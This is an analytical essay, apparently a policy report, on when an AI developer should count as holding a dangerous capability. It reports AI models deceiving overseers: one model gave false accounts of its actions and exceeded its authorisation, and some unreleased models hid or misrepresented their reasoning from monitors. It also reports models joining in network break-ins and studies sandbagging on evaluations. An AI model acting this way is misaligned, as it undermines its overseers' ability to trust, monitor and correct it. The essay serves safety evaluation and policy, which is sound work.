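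OpenAI then had trouble finding every copy of the model behind the Hugging Face attack. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that model family had stopped and that the weights were locked down. On 29 July the company found another version and shut that down too. It removed the copies from their original locations but moved the weights to restricted storage, so the model still exists. OpenAI needed six more days to find a version on its own systems, so an inspector trying to confirm that Larkfield had declared every copy could easily miss one.

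### Misuse by insiders

An employee may be able to do harm with an unreleased model without stealing it. Transformer points out that researchers often test "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the public version's guardrails, and that a malicious insider could use one to mount a large cyberattack. He could also pass the weights to a foreign government. Far fewer people can use a model before its release, but those who can may face fewer restrictions than the public will.

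Insiders matter even more when nobody has yet combined the parts of a capability. A few of Larkfield's engineers could put them together over a weekend without any decision by management, even if the company had honestly declared that it had never assembled the capability. Larkfield could make this harder by limiting who can load the model and by requiring two people to approve large jobs on its chips.

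A recent criminal case shows how useful an employee's ordinary access can be to outsiders. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express, citing a court filing, reported that he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. These are allegations, and they concern conversations and documents, not model weights.

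### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had been more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave false accounts of its actions and tended to exceed its authorisation without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

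Cancelling the release did not remove the weights. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, with further training to reward better behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the company would keep refining the underlying model. Both articles drew on the Wall Street Journal. Neither reports what happened to the finished version OpenAI had meant to sell, but the company planned to investigate what had gone wrong with it, which would be difficult without a copy.

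OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers from a model that might have exceeded their instructions. It didn't change what a thief could copy or an insider could run, and OpenAI was as close to having a usable model as it had been the day before. Yet a rule that counts only released models would never have counted Astra.

### What staff told Axios

Concern about such models seems common among the people who work with them. In November Mills reported for Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had released. Her sources said these models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misrepresented it. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies permanently, and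 some thought training should stop altogether.

The Axios article names none of its sources and gives few details of the tests. The sources disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed. The article attributes the Hugging Face attack to unreleased models, which the companies' own documents show is mostly right, though it leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no comparable document for checking the claim that the newest models may be impossible to contain.

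OpenAI's reply to Axios was that its releases might take longer because of safety requirements it had recently introduced. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Neither reply confirms or disputes the sources' main claim.

If companies start withholding models because they are dangerous, a rule that applies only at release will cover the models that developers consider safe enough to sell and miss the ones that worry them most. OpenAI has already moved some of its checks to an earlier stage. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff begin using it. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has also required automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training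 or testing. Those checks apply to models that people are about to use or are already running. For a model in storage, OpenAI still has to rely on controlling who can copy or load the weights.

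## How much work separates the parts from a working capability

Someone who loads a stored model may still need to give it a harness, train it further, find specialist data and hire people who know how to use the model. If this work takes an afternoon, there is little reason to treat holding the parts differently from holding the capability. Waiting for a demonstration, or counting the time remaining, makes more sense if the work takes a year and may fail. Researchers have measured several of these steps separately, mostly using harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones.

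### Cheap additions to a finished model

The 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which recommended a safety margin for later improvements, also estimated their size in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with C operations and then teaches it to use a web browser. If a model without the browser would have needed C′ training operations to do as well, the gain from the browser is C′/C.

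Most of the techniques surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Teaching a model to use a browser took about 0.01% of the compute used for its original training, and improved its results on one set of questions as much as increasing training compute more than 13-fold would. Some techniques also make a model more expensive to run. Software that had a model assign tasks to copies of itself produced a gain of more than 10 on a coding test, but made each answer about 80 times as expensive.

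Further training typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original run. If Larkfield trained its base model with 10²⁵ operations, 1% would be 10²³, which its full fleet could complete in 3.5 hours by the earlier estimate.

These figures are rough. The researchers took them from other people's papers, ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. The figures also exclude human labour. Many of the gains were narrow. One training method improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but didn't help on many other language tests. Developers have since built several of the techniques into their products, so finished commercial models already have much of the benefit. Larkfield's base model does not, so the techniques would probably improve it more.

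### What a better harness adds

A more recent comparison shows how much a harness can matter. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of AI reasoning, gave GPT-6 Astra a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Those two scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap between harnesses was at least as wide at almost every setting. The scores were 54.8% and 99.9% at the "high" setting, and 17.5% and 98.0% at "low".

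The first harness kept only the notes Astra wrote down. The second also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condensed the game record when it grew too long. The best run with the second harness also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 13.3% on the public version of the games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its earliest moves, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. Sol scored 38.3% with two settings that OpenAI already used in ChatGPT and its coding product. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its finding.

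Both models had been losing track of their own work, and the better harness mostly stopped that. This is good evidence that a poor harness can hide an ability, but weaker evidence that a good one can create an ability the model lacks. The games also have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike a company's network, where defenders may notice an intruder and shut it out.

Tests of programming, which is closer to cyber operations, give mixed results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the problems with a harness built for software engineering and 34% with a general-purpose one. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three coding harnesses on 642 tasks and found that the choice of harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32%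 for the difficulty of the task. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as when the same harness ran twice.

A likely explanation is that a harness has to suit the job, but choosing between two suitable ones makes little difference. Larkfield's coding harness already does much of what an attacking agent would need, so building a better one might help the company very little.

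It is less clear whether harnesses matter more or less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared an elaborate coding harness with a simple one. The elaborate harness was 9.6 percentage points better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 4.1 points better with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) calls the question contested and cites a different test, in which the most capable model gained the most from its harness on the harder problems.

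Stronger models can also build some of the tools they need. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, the model wrote new tools for each game, including search programs and, in longer runs, small software libraries. If models can do this for attacks too, a company with strong weights and an ordinary coding harness may already have most of the software it needs.

### Training a model to do its worst

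The nearest published experiment to Larkfield's situation dates from August 2025. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker they imagined, who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not have built such a model from scratch. The researchers then trained the model using OpenAI's own best reinforcement learning methods.

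A short round of training was enough to bring the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while leaving its general abilities intact.

For biology, the researchers trained the model on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser better. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It did better than human experts on one set of written questions but worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though some of the training had targeted that skill. On most of OpenAI's tests it also did worse than o3, an earlier model that the company had placed below its High threshold for biology.

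The cyber results were poorer. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking exercises, but its score on a separate professional-level set rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every version of the model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints. The model had never refused the cyber tests, so removing refusals could not improve its score. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools and abandoning promising approaches. No other method the researchers tried added more than four percentage points.

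According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field.

OpenAI had a model, a harness, attack exercises, plenty of chips and expert staff, but combining them produced almost no improvement in cyber ability. Holding every item on Larkfield's list therefore does not guarantee the ability to build a cyber weapon.

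Several things make this result less reliable. OpenAI was deciding whether to release the model, and a low score supported the release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their harnesses were simple and they did no further pretraining. Unlike Larkfield's base model, which has had no reinforcement learning, the model had already been through a lot of it, so the extra training had less left to bring out.

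The result is also old. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in that family, including Luna, the cheapest, as High for both cyber and biological or chemical risk. Less than a year earlier, specialised training had failed to bring gpt-oss to that level.

Progress has continued since. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software. According to the programmer Simon Willison's summary of OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. On ExploitGym, the test that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, his summary lists 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for Sol. In 2025, gpt-oss seems to have lacked general ability more than cyber training, and newer models have much more general ability. For Larkfield, the important question may be whether its base model is closer to those of 2025 or those of late 2026.

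Sol's test results suggest that the remaining step can be small. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found flaws in the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, along with building blocks for attacking them, but did not turn these into a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also cautioned about combining Sol with other tools, acknowledging that systems that are acceptable separately can be harmful together. A skilled person might also be able to supply the missing step, though OpenAI's result doesn't show how long that would take.

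### Models that never saw the material

Developers can make further training harder by leaving hazardous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. For some, they first removed documents containing terms linked to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the main collection of training data.

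The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the harder of two tests of hazardous biology. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted this training. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had usually failed within several hundred steps.

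However, all that training took little compute. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips, which Larkfield's whole fleet could match in about six seconds. The 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of the number used to pretrain each model, far below the 1% that further training can take. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

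The researchers think that good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The text collection they used and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and that material was a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous text. But an attacker may not need to train the model. The filtered models could answer questions well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could supply some of the missing knowledge.

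Later studies suggest that the resistance may not last as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) confirmed that filtering withstands retraining better than attempts to remove knowledge afterwards, but also found that larger models need less retraining to recover, as a share of their original training. In *DETER* (2026), the largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical text after only 100,000 tokens of retraining. Predicting medical text is an easier test than answering questions about hazardous biology, so the result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but it does mean that 300 million tokens is not a dependable estimate of how much retraining a filtered model can resist.

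A developer that filters dangerous documents out of its training data may keep them in another folder, in which case it still holds the part its model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents they had removed. An inspector listing everything a developer holds should ask what happened to the removed documents.

A filter would probably do less to keep cyber skills out of a model. Hazardous biology depends partly on specialised facts that appear in relatively few documents, but breaking into computers draws heavily on ordinary programming. Removing everything useful to an attacker would probably make the model bad at writing software. Larkfield could also use its own exercises as training material.

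### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, someone also has to do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of how much AI helps with it. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use routinely. Half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

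Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, versus 55.3% without AI. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore remains possible, but a very large one is unlikely, at least for novices using those models.

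The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners would have had trouble noticing. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, the only task where the researchers checked for this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

The trial made the work easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to join the tasks into a single project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and a trained biologist might get much more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case.

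### How the gap differs between cyber and biology

Almost every part of a cyber capability is software or can be rented. A developer can connect a model to a set of exercises without ordering materials or building anything, and can repeat a failed attempt within minutes. Once a model is good enough, little work may remain. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models began with little more than a capable model, some tools and a set of practice targets. For the strongest models, there is a good case for treating a developer that has the parts as possessing the capability, because outsiders would probably have too little time to detect the last steps and respond.

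That case is much weaker for an ordinary model, as the gpt-oss experiment shows. It is also weaker for the most destructive attacks, since those break-ins were far smaller in scale.

In biology, a working capability also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model's developer usually has none of them. Even if Larkfield's model could provide detailed information about viruses, Larkfield would still need a laboratory and people who could work in it. Inspectors can look for both and ask suppliers what the company has bought. A parts rule for biological weapons should therefore count the laboratory as well as the weights. The weights would still need guarding, since a group that already had a laboratory might need only the model.

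Much of this evidence comes from models that are now out of date. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, and no worst-case training study of a 2026 model comparable to OpenAI's. The harness comparisons are more recent, but they used puzzles and programming tasks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers need to do worst-case training before releasing a model's weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

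The most useful missing figure for Larkfield is how much further training a strong 2026 base model would need to become a capable attacker. The leading developers have the models and chips to find out, but none appears to have published an answer.

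## Whether tests can prove a capability that nobody has used

If one of those developers trained its strongest base model to attack networks and the model succeeded, the developer could hardly deny having the capability. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the testers might have written poor prompts, chosen an unsuitable harness or stopped the training too early.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the quality of the test matters. Suppose there is an even chance that Larkfield's base model could become a capable attacker. A quick test would detect this ability 60% of the time if the model had it, and would never report it if the model didn't. If the quick test found nothing, the chance that the model has the ability would fall only to 29%. A thorough test that detected the ability 95% of the time would lower the chance to about 5%. Repeating the quick test would add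 little if it missed the ability for the same reason both times.

### Showing an ability and having it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) proposes informal definitions of exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if it would do so given some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. If a reasonable prompt would work but the tester doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from that tester.

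It is therefore difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, since nobody can try every prompt.

This definition of possession suits a model that customers reach over the internet, because they can change only their prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes abilities that someone with the weights could easily bring out by further training. Larkfield has the weights, and so would a thief who copied them, so a test of what either could do has to include training.

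### How a strong elicitation test works

Testers usually start with prompts. They might show the model worked examples, tell it to act as an expert or rephrase the task. This takes little effort but is unreliable, because a wording that helps one model may do nothing for another. Testers then add tools and a harness that suits the task, which can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores.

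If the model still fails, testers can train it. In supervised training they give it correct solutions to imitate, which somebody must be able to produce. If nobody can, testers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, as long as a program can check them, as it might for Larkfield's exercises. But if the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reward, and the test may miss an ability that a few good examples would have brought out.

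Training can also create an ability that the model did not have before, just as a year of lessons can teach someone enough French to pass an exam they had failed. The amount of training needed gives some indication of whether it revealed an ability or created one. A model that improves greatly after one example probably had most of the ability already, while one that needs millions of examples has probably learned something new. There is no agreed point at which revealing an ability becomes teaching it.

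Whether training reveals a skill or teaches it matters much more for judging whether a developer's earlier declaration was honest than for judging how close the developer is to a usable capability. If Larkfield could turn its model into a capable attacker with 3.5 hours of training on its own chips, it is 3.5 hours of computing away from that capability in either case.

### The password experiments of 2024

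To test how well elicitation works, researchers need a model with a hidden ability they already know about. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to perform well when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, training on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the ability. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

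The results were worse without good examples. When the researchers used solutions from a weaker model, they recovered only part of the ability, however many solutions they supplied. They pointed out that this weakened the evidence from an Anthropic test of Claude 3, which had used an earlier Claude model's answers as examples. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability if the locked model started at a reasonable level, but in mathematics the model started so badly that it found too few correct solutions to learn from.

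This is a problem for testing the most dangerous abilities. If a model can attack a system in ways that no human expert can, no expert can write the demonstration that would elicit that ability.

The experiments used small models that are now more than two years old, and the artificial locks on them may have been easier to undo than a natural failure to perform. In a simplified version of the experiments, tiny models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards.

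### Looking for deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK's AI Security Institute studied whether testers could detect it, using a contest described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their real ability on at least one test. Another team investigated the models without knowing which two these were or how the first team had trained any of the five.

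The investigators first had 160 hours of working time to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models.

| Model | Was it underperforming? | Investigators' confidence that it was, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
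| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The investigators judged one of the five models correctly in the first stage and two in the second. Their percentages probably overstate how sure they were, since the rules rewarded firm answers. Even so, after the first stage they recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. Yew was a copy of a small, honest model with extra layers that did nothing. Because it looked large, the investigators expected more from it and mistook its ordinary errors for deliberate ones.

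Deliberate concealment can defeat some tests. Reading answers and changing prompts were of little use against the harder models. Probes, which are simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did better and correctly pointed to Cedar. But they also raised false alarms, and the investigators didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Training was the most successful method. A single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of both underperforming models, although the investigators ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, where the researchers confirmed it only afterwards. But training also improved some honest models, including Baobab, which gained ten percentage points on a set of hard science questions. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking exercises even though it had been underperforming by only 13, so most of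 that gain was not recovered ability.

Testers may thus be able to remove underperformance without being able to prove that it was there. Removal may be enough for a regulator who wants to know what a model can do, but it would not settle whether the developer, or the model, had been hiding something. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* says detection also matters because a model that underperforms on purpose may be deceptive in other ways. It also warns that training on correct demonstrations may be impractical for open-ended tasks, and that outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model.

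The contest used only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of investigators. The underperformance was also artificial. A model that had to reason about when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, or might resist training in ways that these models did not.

Other methods have had mixed results. Psychologists who suspect that a patient is faking memory loss sometimes use a multiple-choice test. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing, so a score of 10 suggests that the patient knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small language models that were told to do badly. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so the method did not work. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions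 on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews the field and reports that probes work differently from model to model and have difficulty detecting new kinds of deception.

*Propensities Please* (2026) points out a more basic problem. Underperformance can only be measured against the model's true ability, which testers may not know. Its researchers instead took questions that models had already answered correctly, presented them as part of a test for dangerous capabilities, and checked whether the scores fell. This can show that a model is inclined to underperform, but not that it did so on any particular test.

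It is unclear how often models deliberately underperform on tests without being told to. According to CMS's *New Frontier AI Trends Report released*, the AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but had no evidence of them attempting it spontaneously. For Larkfield's base model, which has had no further training, the bigger worry is probably that testers will put too little effort into drawing out its abilities, rather than that the model will conceal them.

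### Three standards of proof

Since tests can miss so much, a rule about possession has to specify how much evidence is enough. It could require that somebody has demonstrated the capability, or only that competent testers cannot rule it out. It could also rely on something easier to measure that tends to go with the capability, such as the amount of computing used in training.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how the first two differ in practice. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

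On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments. Without waiting for proof, it tightened the protection of Astra's weights, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, including during training. It also paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements.

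Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra met it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but the company worried that this was because Astra had seen answers in training. It therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. On a well-protected operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

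The unreported flaws are the most convincing evidence, because there were no published attacks on them for Astra to memorise. But the examples cover browsers and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI also doesn't specify how much the experts guided the model. So even the finding of 1 September involved some judgement about how well the results would apply to other targets.

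If OpenAI had waited until it had demonstrated the capability, the stricter controls would have started 25 days later. During that time Astra's weights would have been just as useful to a thief as they were on the day of the announcement.

A regulator who took the "cannot be ruled out" standard literally could apply it to almost any untested model, including Larkfield's, because nobody can rule out a capability without looking for it. OpenAI's case included positive evidence, since Astra had done well on the tests the company had already run. A workable rule would need similar evidence, such as a strong result on a partial test that the developer cannot explain away. A developer with no results would have a duty to test, but would not count as a possessor until it had results.

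### False findings and missed ones

The right standard also depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that a model has the dangerous capability, M the cost of missing it, and F the cost of wrongly finding it. If precautions would prevent the harm, they are worth taking when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when:

**p > F / (F + M)**

If missing the capability would be 99 times as harmful as a false finding, a 1% chance that it exists is enough to justify precautions. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the chance has to exceed 50%. If a false finding is nine times as harmful as a miss, the chance has to exceed 90%.

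In the Larkfield case, the 29% chance that the capability existed after a quick test failed to find it would justify guarding the weights, because extra security is a small burden compared with the harm a stolen cyber weapon could do. Even the 5% chance left after a thorough test might justify it. Neither figure would come close to justifying a prison sentence, and a legislature should want a demonstrated capability before allowing one. Nobody can put reliable figures on these burdens and harms, but a rule can still set a lower standard of proof for milder consequences.

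OpenAI's handling of its Astra model gives some idea of how a false finding would burden a developer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Over the following weeks, the company delayed parts of both development and release, although some of that was a response to the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI then restricted the model's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. OpenAI also warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including network defense.

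If Astra had turned out to be harmless, OpenAI would have lost several weeks and frustrated some customers. Defenders outside the company would also have gone without a useful tool. If OpenAI had wrongly dismissed the early results, it might have used security meant for a weaker model to guard one that could break into well-protected systems.

A regulator who had followed the investigators' first verdicts in the sandbagging contest would have restricted all three honest models and approved Cedar. If such errors were common, developers would soon stop taking the findings seriously.

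### Perplexity as a stand-in

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. These would serve as a stand-in that developers could measure before testing for any dangerous capability. Developers would not cross the limits until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea.

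At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate log-perplexity, testers take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

**log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N**

Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to each token in order. Suppose a line of code has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to that average, or about 2.15, so the model was on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of zero.

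OpenAI published scores for its models going back to GPT-3.5. According to the Hindustan Times, the test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training. Microsoft then reported a score for its MAI-2 Base model on the same text. The third column below converts each score into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual.

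| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% | None given |
| OpenAI model that produced new mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
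| Next expected window | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" in that last window but admits he doesn't know what they will be. The window begins 0.06 below the score of the model that produced new mathematics, a smaller gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Counting a capability before anyone brings it out

Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining or as soon as it ends. They don't need a harness, attack exercises or further training, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing prompts. A perplexity limit would therefore apply to latent capability at a stage when a test for cyber skills might find nothing.

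Unlike a serious test, measuring the model's perplexity would not require Larkfield to assemble the capability, so Larkfield would have no new weights to guard afterwards. Managers would also find it harder to stay ignorant on purpose, because developers routinely track this kind of score during training.

Pachocki gives another reason to look for alternatives to behavioural tests. He expects models in the next window to be better at recognising when someone is testing or training them, and today's main methods of checking their behaviour to become less reliable. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and that work on monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

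Some researchers outside OpenAI welcomed the proposal. In reactions collected by Zvi Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits on. Another METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, doubted it was exactly the right metric for slowing development but preferred it to measuring computing power, because much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently.

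### Comparing scores between companies

Perplexity depends on the text as well as the model. A model trained mostly on code will probably do well on OpenAI's test, and one trained mostly on novels will do worse, even if it is just as capable overall. Pachocki chose OpenAI's code as the text because the company relies on that score in its own work. He acknowledges that the score is a poor guide to older models such as GPT-3 because of what they were trained on.

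Scores also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In the example above, the model gave the whole line of code a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.1. Another company's model could give the line the same probability but split it into two tokens instead of three. Its log-perplexity would then be 1.15 rather than 0.77, even though both models predicted the line equally well.

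This may affect OpenAI's own figures, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published graph may not correct for the change.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested reducing the problem by reporting bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text and so doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits it. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Jessica Taylor and Vie McCoy, proposes another correction. Microsoft's figure of 0.819 needed no correction because the company uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Suleyman called that access a special case. Larkfield could not repeat the measurement unless OpenAI shared its private code, so a common limit would need a different test set that every developer could use.

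### From a score to a cyberattack

As Pachocki concedes, a perplexity score doesn't show which abilities a model has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, made the same point in response to the published scores. The complaint predates the proposal, and a forum discussion titled *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* quotes the argument that GPT-3's importance had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard collection of text.

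Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI's model made real progress in mathematics, but questions how much of that progress was due to its lower perplexity. Models have been improving in many ways at once, so perplexity can fall while mathematical ability rises without one causing the other.

Equal improvements in the score also don't mean equal improvements in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares prediction scores to human reaction times, which are somewhat related to intelligence but not proportional to it. Real text also contains some unpredictability that no model can remove, and nobody knows how much. As models approach that floor, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Each new limit might therefore have to be set closer to the previous one.

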